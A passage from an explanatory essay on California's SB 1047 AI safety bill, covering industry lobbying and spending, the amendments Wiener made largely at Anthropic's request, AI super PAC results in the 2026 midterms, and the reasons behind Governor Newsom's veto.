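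PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters in the November 2026 midterms considered the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, so no more than about 3 in 10 could have named AI. Data centers became an issue in the Ohio Senate race, where exit polling by CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed building them nearby voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. Many of those voters may have preferred Brown anyway, and their concern was construction in their own communities rather than the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

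## What did industry lobbying and election spending change?

Lobbying changed the text of SB 1047 much more visibly than it changed votes. In August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote the bill largely as Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic softened its position, but nearly all of the bill's other prominent opponents still opposed it. AI companies began spending heavily on elections only in 2025, too late to affect SB 1047, and much of that money went to candidates who lost.

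### Who lobbied on each side

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. A Senate staff analysis counted more than three opponents for every supporter. That ratio is a poor measure of pressure because it counts a two-person start-up the same as a trade association with hundreds of members.

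The largest companies often worked through such associations. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported in the summer of 2024 that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against the bill or belonged to groups that were. Membership doesn't prove that a company agreed with its association. In their own names, IBM opposed the bill outright, Google opposed it unless Wiener amended it, and Meta expressed "concerns".

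The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most prominent campaign against the bill. It set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives and warned that the bill would let China take the lead in AI. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter in which founders said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. According to *Lies and deception*, an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, a16z also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

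The bill's supporters included its three co-sponsors, the nonprofits Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps to write and promote it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the three groups were responsible for many of the bill's specifics and much of its support. They commissioned polls and provided witnesses. More than a hundred researchers at leading AI companies eventually endorsed the bill too.

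### How much did they spend?

California requires organizations that hire lobbyists to report their spending every quarter. The figures below come from CalMatters' analyses of those reports, its later article *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* and Tech Policy Press. They cover lobbying on every subject, not only AI.

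| Organization | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.7 million, July–September alone | More than $3.5 million |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000, July–September | At least $4.6 million |
| Amazon | More than $918,000, July–September | – |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | $300,000 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Nearly $7.4 million | $60,000, January–June |
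| Chamber of Progress | – | Nearly $200,000, January–June |
| TechNet | – | Nearly $200,000, January–June |

The main problem with these figures is that filings seldom split spending by bill. Organizations may simply list bill numbers, and they don't have to disclose which officials their lobbyists met or which lobbyist worked on which bill. A filing by the nonprofit TechEquity for the first three months of 2025, shown by California Target Book, lists SB 1047 beside several other bills, months after the veto.

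Google's lobbying total, for example, is a misleading measure of what it spent against SB 1047. The company opposed the bill and spent more on California lobbying in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined. But LAist reports that Google paid $9.75 million of its third-quarter total to two associations that ran advertisements against bills to make technology platforms pay for journalism. That left about $950,000 for everything else that quarter, and Google mentioned more than 30 bills in its filing.

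Even $950,000 was more than three times what Google had spent in an average quarter earlier that year, so the company may well have lobbied harder on AI. But Wiener said that Google's work against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and was mostly online. His account is fairly credible, because a politician whose bill has just died has good reason to exaggerate the opposition.

Some money also appears twice in the filings. Google had to report the $7 million it gave to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had to report the same money when it spent it. Adding those two rows of the table would therefore greatly overstate actual spending.

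OpenAI spent very little on lobbying for a company of its importance, and KQED reports that it hired its first Sacramento lobbyist only in the spring of 2024. The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, reported spending more than $17.3 million that year. The 2024 figures don't suggest that AI developers overwhelmed the legislature with paid lobbyists, though they don't measure the effect of a16z's public campaign.

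CalMatters also found that corporate lobbying got the desired result about 60 percent of the time. It counted opposition as successful only if a bill failed in the legislature. By that standard, all lobbying against SB 1047 was unsuccessful, because the legislature passed the bill.

### What opponents told legislators

Few of the main opponents told legislators that the danger was imaginary. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called protecting Californians "a laudable goal" but said the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Four days later, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told the chair of the Assembly's fiscal committee in a letter that it shared the goal of safe AI, but argued that the bill would stifle innovation and harm the state's economy.

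The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) is especially useful evidence because it was a last appeal to Assembly members before they voted. The Chamber and its allies argued that the federal government was already acting, that compliance would be expensive, that developers would be liable for other people's misuse, and that the bill would discourage open-source models. Only one word resembled the science-fiction charge. In a passage complaining about vague wording, they called the risk of AI-assisted weapons "speculative". If they had thought that disbelief in catastrophe would win votes, they would probably have given that argument more space.

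Some of their other arguments were wrong. The Chamber wrote that a developer would be liable for any potential harm from a model that someone else built from the developer's. By then Wiener had limited the bill to harms that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. *Lies and deception* identifies a similar error in a16z's claim that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for hazardous purposes. The bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty.

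*Lies and deception* also traces how such claims gained authority. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist whose company a16z had invested in, wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. Eight members of Congress then wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, Nancy Pelosi cited both Li and the members, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members. The Chamber's alert quoted Pelosi too. A state legislator could easily have mistaken these statements for several independent judgments. The article is a hostile account, and people who cite one another may still have reached their views separately. But the pattern resembles the cue-taking that researchers have found among legislators.

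Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo made a more careful case in an August 19 letter to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker and most powerful member. They wrote that the bill lacked a sound basis in evidence and emphasized "speculative misuse" over demonstrable harms such as scams and nonconsensual pornography (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). This was a serious version of the science-fiction charge, made by experienced fellow Democrats nine days before the vote, but Rivas still supported the bill.

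### What Wiener changed on August 15

Wiener announced his largest set of amendments on August 15, as the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–3. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Most of the amendments match requests in a letter that Anthropic (2024) had sent to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, on July 23.

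| Earlier text | Amended text | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|
| A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee developers | No new division; an existing agency would take over its main duties | Anthropic |
| Developers would certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Statements of compliance, with no new criminal liability | Anthropic; Y Combinator's founders had complained about jail |
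| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the developer's safety protocol | Anthropic proposed judging care this way |
| The attorney general could seek penalties before any harm occurred | Penalties only after harm, or for an imminent risk | Anthropic |
| Developers would specify their tests before training | They would record specific tests before release | Anthropic wanted less rigid testing rules |
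| Uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Removed | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies |
| No permanent cost threshold for people who adapt an existing model | No duties for anyone spending less than $10 million on this | Anthropic proposed a similar threshold; open-source developers had raised concerns |

An amendment that matches a request may have had another cause, especially when several groups had complained about the same provision. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, for example, had suggested in June that the Frontier Model Division have fewer tasks. But the number of matches makes coincidence very unlikely, and Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

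Wiener did not make all the changes Anthropic requested. He kept the requirement that cloud computing providers identify certain customers, which Anthropic had asked him to remove, and the 72-hour deadline for developers to report safety incidents, which it had asked him to extend to 15 days. Anthropic also asked him to narrow the whistleblower protections, but he changed them only slightly. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred.

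Wiener made some parts of the bill stricter at the same time. The state would now issue binding rules for auditors, and auditors who knowingly made false statements could face penalties. He also narrowed an exemption for publicly available information to cover only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so a developer couldn't use it to excuse a model that turned obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon.

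Anthropic had reported no California lobbying expenses for 2024, yet it had more traceable influence over the bill's text than companies that spent far more. Most of the industry opposed the bill, so Anthropic could offer rare support in return for changes. A major developer's support would have undermined the claim that nobody could comply with the bill. Anthropic had also written its own safety protocol and could explain from experience which requirements were hard to meet.

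### An answer to skeptics in the text itself

Anthropic's July letter includes a direct attempt to deal with people who didn't believe in catastrophic risk. The company argued that the state should wait to punish developers until something had gone wrong, and it proposed a system with three parts:

1. Companies that trained models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol, but they could decide what was in it.
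2. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company had no protocol, didn't implement it, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
3. If a catastrophe did happen, and a weak protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

Anthropic wrote that holding companies liable after a catastrophe "should appeal to honest skeptics of catastrophic risk". Such skeptics could take few precautions and accept the risk of liability. A company that considers an AI-assisted pandemic impossible should expect never to pay for one.

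This answer is clever because a skeptic can accept it without changing their mind about the danger. But it has a weakness as policy. If a disaster killed thousands of people, the deterrent would already have failed, and the company might be unable to pay for the damage.

Wiener's amendments did little to reduce opposition. They moved the bill a long way toward Anthropic's design, but less than two weeks later Chamber of Progress called it a law based on science fiction fantasies. If disbelief in catastrophic risk had been the main obstacle, removing most penalties for violations that caused no harm should have won over some of the bill's organized opponents. The test was incomplete, though, because Wiener kept the annual audits and court orders, which would have cost a skeptical company money even if no catastrophe ever came.

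In July, Anthropic gave a different explanation for the opposition, blaming provisions that had little to do with preventing catastrophes. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's supporters had underrated the problem of collateral damage "until very late in the process".

### Did the concessions buy any support?

Anthropic was the only major developer to move toward the bill after the amendments. In an August letter, it described the new text as halfway between the original and its own proposal, and said that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It did not endorse the bill, which it had promised in July to support only if Wiener made every change it had asked for.

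| Who | Before August 15 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not support the bill | Cautiously favorable |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Still strongly opposed |
| National Venture Capital Association | Opposed | Asked Newsom for a veto |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Opposed | Praised the amendments, still opposed |
| Russell Wald, Stanford's AI institute | Opposed | Still opposed |

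OpenAI, by contrast, publicly opposed the bill the week after the amendments, arguing that AI policy should be federal (Fortune, 2024). Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, gave the bill lukewarm support shortly before the Assembly vote, but no evidence links his decision to the amendments. Some individual critics did change their minds about the bill, including Samuel Hammond, a fellow at a centrist think tank.

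Other opponents had objections that no amendment of this kind could meet. A Meta lobbyist had said the week before that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". The Chamber told legislators that the bill was broken at its core and that they should support a national approach. Concessions on perjury or testing do little to satisfy someone who doesn't want a state law at all. Wald complained instead that Wiener had appeased a couple of leading AI companies without addressing the concerns of academics and open-source developers.

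The effect on votes is harder to judge. Opposition in the Senate grew between its two floor votes, even though amendments had softened the bill. But the bill had also become better known and drawn more criticism from Congress, so the increase doesn't show that the amendments backfired.

Irwin is a better test because she had raised specific concerns. Wiener removed the division that she had doubted the state could staff, but this was not enough to keep her vote, and she switched from yes to no. The change may not have resolved her concern, since the existing agency given the division's duties would also have needed experts.

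However, the amendments may have kept supporters who would otherwise have left. SB 1047 passed the Assembly with at most seven votes to spare, so losing eight supporters would have defeated it. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. The amendments also gave supporters a better argument on the floor, where Steve Bennett could say that developers would only have to make reasonable efforts.

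The concessions may also have gotten the bill through Wicks's committee, where it had been in the suspense file and could have died. Both Anthropic and the venture capital association had written to Wicks, and after the hearing she spoke of finding guardrails that would not stifle innovation. She voted for the bill on the floor. If she had required the changes, lobbying would have affected the outcome in a way that roll calls don't show. However, Calvin presents the changes as Wiener's own amendments, and Wiener also had a reason to soften the bill for Newsom, who could veto it alone.

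### Two bills that fared worse

Lobbyists did much better against two other technology bills that session, and neither dealt with anything resembling science fiction.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as housing, finance, insurance and health care, according to KQED. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill after the Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment.

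Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children had won unanimous votes until it reached the same committee, Pluribus News reports. The committee's amendments, which closely followed Meta's recommendations, lowered the fines and made violations harder to prove. Lowenthal said the amendments had "completely changed" the bill's intent, and he shelved it. He thought opponents had targeted the appropriations process because they were confident in their relationships there.

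These cases count against the idea that legislators rejected only speculative dangers. Critics of SB 1047 said the legislature should deal with present problems. Discrimination and harm to children are such problems, yet both bills failed in the legislature, while SB 1047 passed. The comparison is not controlled, because the two bills had different authors and covered many more companies than SB 1047. A narrow bill about catastrophes may have threatened fewer businesses than a broad one about everyday harms.

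The effect of lobbying can't be judged by floor votes alone. The committee changed Lowenthal's bill and he then gave up on it, so his colleagues never had to vote against protecting children.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

AI companies began spending on elections in 2025 through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began with at least $100 million. Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* lists its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI with his wife Anna.

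According to CalMatters, Meta put $20 million into its own California committee in July 2025 to support candidates who favored fewer AI regulations. It also launched the American Technology Excellence Project to fight AI laws nationwide. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to a committee called California Leads, which had more than $9.5 million in cash at the end of the year.

Meta and Google also gave money to sitting legislators. In September 2024, two weeks after the California legislature adjourned, Google gave $107,500 in one day to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, an average of less than $2,700 each. Those payments came too late to persuade anyone to vote against SB 1047, unless the recipients expected them. In August 2025, Meta contributed up to $5,900 each to 20 members of the legislature and gave $150,000 to the state Democratic Party.

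Federal lobbying grew at the same time. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Their fourth-quarter earnings from this work were 38 percent higher than a year earlier.

AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent $250 million on the November 2026 midterm elections. The day after the vote, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side the companies backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

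The groups could still claim a high success rate by counting every race, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that they went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. Backing a safe incumbent may earn goodwill, but it doesn't change who holds the seat.

The AI groups lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which campaigned on the pro-safety side, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That gives its own campaign too much credit, because Democrats won control of Congress that day and many of those Republicans would probably have lost without any argument about AI.

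The industry's money embarrassed some candidates. *The AI Election* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable. Campaigns spent an estimated $60 million on these ads. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. One of the new ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the election that the super PACs were already changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

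The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. Its count shows what campaigns thought would work, but not whether the advertisements won votes. The most common themes were the cost of living, data centers and corruption in Washington, although some candidates warned about AI's dangers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also emphasizes opposition to data centers. A Democrat who won by promising to stop a data center has no particular reason to support a bill about AI-assisted pandemics.

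### Did the threat of spending change any legislator's vote?

No state legislator is known to have changed a vote on a frontier AI bill because of this election money. The most specific claim comes from Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, which supports AI regulation. She told CalMatters that the companies' election funds have "a chilling effect" on legislators who fear becoming targets, but she did not name any. Her claim is plausible, and a legislator who was afraid would have good reason not to say so.

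The dates rule out much of the possible effect. The new groups didn't exist when California voted on SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Meta funded its California committee. Illinois is a better test, because its legislature acted in 2026, when the super PACs had plenty of money and had shown they would spend it. Illinois's SB 315 still became law, with an audit requirement that California and New York had left out.

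Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, both ran for Congress in 2026. Their races could not have affected votes their colleagues had already cast. A defeat could discourage other legislators from writing frontier AI bills, and a victory could encourage them, but either effect would appear only in later sessions.

### Money or a divided industry?

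Some observers credit lobbying with the defeat of SB 1047. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, describes the firm's campaign as "a winning crusade". MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* found the veto unsurprising after such intense lobbying. Both judgments rest mostly on the fact that the veto followed the lobbying. The campaign failed to stop the bill in either chamber, so if it did defeat the bill, it did so by influencing Newsom, and the people who appealed to him privately may have mattered more than the money.

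The companies were also less united than the list of opponents suggests. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) contrasted Anthropic's cautious support with OpenAI's warning that the bill could "stifle innovation". When experts and companies disagree in public, a legislator can cite a respectable source for either vote, and the industry can less credibly claim to speak for everyone who understands the technology.

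Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025, even though Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying in California in 2025, far more than in any earlier year. If spending decided the outcomes, one would expect SB 53 to have done worse than SB 1047.

SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, and the industry may have influenced what the bill left out more than whether it passed. It closely resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal and includes the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic had failed to get from Wiener. It omits the third part, shared liability after a catastrophe, although that was the part Anthropic had designed with skeptics in mind.

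## Why did Governor Newsom veto SB 1047?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one day before his deadline. He wrote that the bill singled out models by their size, ignored how people would use them and lacked a basis in evidence, but he did not dismiss AI catastrophes as science fiction. Earlier that month, he had said he worried that California could lose its lead in AI. That concern fits his record better than his written objections, which don't fully explain the veto.

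### What Newsom objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first criticized the bill for using training cost and computing power to decide which models to cover. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom had a point about small models. In April, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had told senators about a 2022 model that generated tens of thousands of toxins, and that model was too small for the bill to cover. But this is a reason to regulate dangerous small models as well, not to leave large ones alone. A partial law gives false security only if people mistake it for a complete one. In the same month as the veto, Newsom signed several narrow AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and performers' likenesses, and he did not raise that worry about any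 of them in his veto message.

He also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill applied the same strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. For instance, a small model might help run a power grid while a large one answers customers' questions.

Industry groups had asked Newsom for a veto on similar grounds. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse".

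Regulating AI by use makes good sense for harms like discriminatory lending, but much less for the harms SB 1047 addressed. If a bank's model discriminates against borrowers, the state can find the bank and fine it, but somebody who wants to make a pathogen won't follow rules about high-risk uses. The blog Astral Codex Ten made much the same point about terrorists who adapt a company's model for their own purposes.

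Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had offered a better alternative in their August letter to the Assembly's speaker, which they copied to Newsom. They wanted federal rules to control the physical tools people need to build such weapons. Newsom didn't take up that idea in his veto message.

Newsom's last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant a study of how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities, since he then said that rules must keep pace with the technology.

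In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, because leading AI researchers had helped craft it. But experts can also put a threshold in the wrong place, so this isn't a complete answer. Wiener could have added that SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted by requiring developers to test their models and keep detailed records of the results.

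### Which version of the science-fiction charge did he accept?

Newsom accepted that catastrophic harm was possible. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. He could have justified the veto without these statements, and they made it harder for him to oppose every later bill on the subject. In his reply that day, Wiener welcomed the governor's agreement that the risks were real.

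Newsom partly accepted the milder claim that the harm is unproven. He wrote that a California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and his own new laws on "specific, known risks". But he didn't conclude that the state should wait for people to die before acting. These views are consistent if tests can reveal a danger before it causes a disaster.

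Wiener had already cited evidence of that kind in his August letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Newsom did not explain why such evidence was insufficient or how much more he would need.

Newsom's veto message contains only a hint of the argument that focusing on catastrophic risks distracts from present harms. He thanked the legislature for its bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks", but he didn't say that SB 1047 distracted from them. His list of current risks included threats to critical infrastructure, which were among the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

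Some opponents celebrated the veto as if Newsom had accepted their whole case against the bill, although he had explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had campaigned against the bill, wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that SB 1047 dealt with speculative risks, and used Newsom's words about evidence to support that view.

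### What he said at Dreamforce

Newsom had discussed the bill publicly with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, on September 17 at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. The fullest account is TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) adds a few quotations.

| Subject | Reported remarks, September 17 | Veto message, September 29 |
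|---|---|---|
| California's lead in AI | "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" | The state has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies |
| Open-source developers | SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect" on them | Not mentioned |
| Proven and unproven risks | He had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones | Rules need evidence and science |
| Extreme risks | He felt a responsibility to address them | The state can't wait for a catastrophe |
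| Dangerous small models | – | The bill leaves them out |
| How people use a model | – | The bill ignores it |

Newsom came closest to the science-fiction charge in his remark about demonstrable and hypothetical risks. Both outlets reported it as a question he was weighing, and neither quoted him calling the risks in SB 1047 hypothetical. "I can't solve for everything," he said later in the conversation. "What can we solve for?" That is closer to the crowding-out complaint than anything in his veto message. It also fits his signing of five bills that day about problems AI had already caused, such as false election content.

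Newsom also said that many people, including some of AI's strongest promoters, had "more extreme concerns" about the technology, and that this left him in a difficult position. He hinted that people had exaggerated how quickly SB 1047 would disrupt the industry. He worried more that signing the wrong bills over several years could profoundly affect California's competitiveness.

The audience worked in technology, so Newsom may have emphasized what it wanted to hear. The remarks are still valuable evidence, because he made them before he announced a decision, when he had less need to defend one. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket took them seriously, lowering the bill's chances from 46 to 20 percent that day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

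### Do his reasons fit together?

Wiener complained that Newsom was saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, went through the veto message line by line and made the same criticism more harshly. Newsom had worried at Dreamforce that the bill would harm small developers, but in the veto message he objected that it left small models out. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would obviously not have been more likely to sign a bill that covered more models.

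Newsom's objections that the bill was too broad and too narrow are compatible. If danger depends mostly on how people use a model, a size threshold will cover a huge model used for harmless work and miss a small one used to design toxins.

But it is hard to believe that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it ignored small models and high-risk uses. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a size threshold and has no test for where people use a model.

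Newsom also passed up the chance to fix the bill. Wiener wrote that he would have welcomed this input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes", which implies that he hadn't received it. Newsom generally doesn't comment on pending legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, but he sometimes negotiates in private. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he said he had offered its supporters several amendments, which they had not accepted. He could have proposed a better threshold for SB 1047 if he had thought one would rescue the bill.

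Pelosi's reaction adds to the doubt. She thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to succeed instead of big tech. That would be an odd reason to thank a governor who wanted stricter rules for small models, but it makes sense if she saw the veto as a way to protect California's AI developers.

### Did members of Congress persuade him?

Lofgren was the first of the prominent House Democrats to write to Wiener, on August 7. She doubted the evidence of catastrophic risk and also said his bill relied on standards and tests that didn't yet exist. He replied that the federal standards agency had just issued a detailed draft, and that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

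On August 15, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California, including Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom urging a veto. According to Roll Call, they wrote that methods for understanding AI's risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". They also feared that it would harm open-source software and the state's economy. They acknowledged that it was somewhat unusual for members of Congress to comment on a state bill.

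Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill a day later. Her *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Some observers suspected a family motive, because Wiener and Pelosi's daughter might one day compete for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, also wrote that the bill needed more work.

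Lofgren's wording, at least, seems to have reached the governor's office. In her August 7 letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats posted, she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words in his veto message to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. A phrase that long is unlikely to match by coincidence, so whoever drafted the message had probably read her letter or something that quoted it.

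That shows where the language came from but not what caused the veto. A governor who had already decided to veto the bill would still look for respectable reasons, and he could find them in a letter from the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

Newsom rejected Lofgren and Eshoo's view that California should leave AI regulation to Congress, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". That September he also vetoed another of Wiener's bills, which would have required speed warnings in new cars, partly because federal regulators were already studying the idea. He didn't give a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, which makes his support for some state law on AI more believable.

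Lofgren praised the veto anyway. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she repeated that any rules should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose" and should come from the federal government.

### Did investors and lobbyists persuade him?

In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Newsom recounted watching two leading figures in AI argue backstage at Dreamforce about whether he should sign SB 1047. He said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was", and how persuasive that person is.

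He may have been joking, or politely keeping both sides hopeful. Taken literally, the remark suggests people who could reach him by phone had an advantage over those who could only sign letters.

Several opponents had that kind of access. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a Politico report, says that opponents hired lobbying firms and that some of the firms' principals had ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, an adviser close to the governor, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Transformer also says that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor close to Newsom and Pelosi, reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill.

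When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped rally technology executives behind him and gave $200,000 to the campaign, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Los Angeles Times lists Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000.

The bill's sponsors blamed this kind of influence. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said on the day of the veto that it showed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Astral Codex Ten's account, based on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, suggests that Newsom was repaying favors. But these people had just lost and had not seen the decision being made. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that Conway's motive for opposing the bill was unclear, and says only that he "apparently" lobbied against it, so the central claim was hearsay.

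Supporters of the bill also pressed Newsom to sign it. KQED reports that industry insiders on both sides lobbied his office heavily during the month he had to decide. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry, including prominent Democrats, signed a letter asking him to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

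The technology industry did not always get what it wanted from Newsom. In 2024 he signed a bill against addictive social media feeds for children, which Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed. He was angry when NetChoice sued over an earlier law to protect children online. His support for both measures suggests that donations and friendships alone did not decide his vetoes.

### Or did he simply agree with the opponents?

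Newsom had been enthusiastic about technology long before anyone lobbied him on SB 1047. In 2013 he published a book about how technology could reinvent government. The founders of Google attended his wedding, and Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. He became interested in politics partly because he was irritated by a city rule that required him to install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop.

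The labor leader Lorena Gonzalez told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom's "favorite word is 'innovation.'" She meant it as a criticism, and her unions had repeatedly lost to him on driverless trucks. If she is right about his views, he might have vetoed SB 1047 without a call from Conway, which makes secret pressure less necessary to explain the veto.

California also had a lot to lose if he was right. In a press release on the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) said the state accounted for a quarter of the world's generative AI patents and conference papers. Newsom and the legislature had just closed a $56 billion budget gap. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, who had called the bill a science fiction fantasy a month earlier, told the Los Angeles Times that the governor was mindful of how much the state's budget depended on a healthy technology industry.

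Investors apparently didn't expect SB 1047 to cost large technology companies much. Mowshowitz found no noticeable movement in the companies' share prices on September 17, when a veto suddenly became more likely, or on the first trading day after the veto. Share prices are weaker evidence about the start-ups and open-source developers Newsom said he was worried about. Even if he overestimated the danger to the industry, his concern could have been sincere.

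Some people believed Newsom's stated reasons. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "welcome news" that the governor saw the need for safety policies, though Anthropic would have to work with him on the next bill. Mowshowitz could find only one commentator, the bill's critic Dean Ball, who thought even part of the explanation was genuine.

### National ambitions

Many people expected Newsom to run for president. Mowshowitz and Transformer both suggest that he vetoed SB 1047 with that in mind, since a candidate would not want to alienate rich donors in Silicon Valley. Neither cites a conversation, document or aide to support this.

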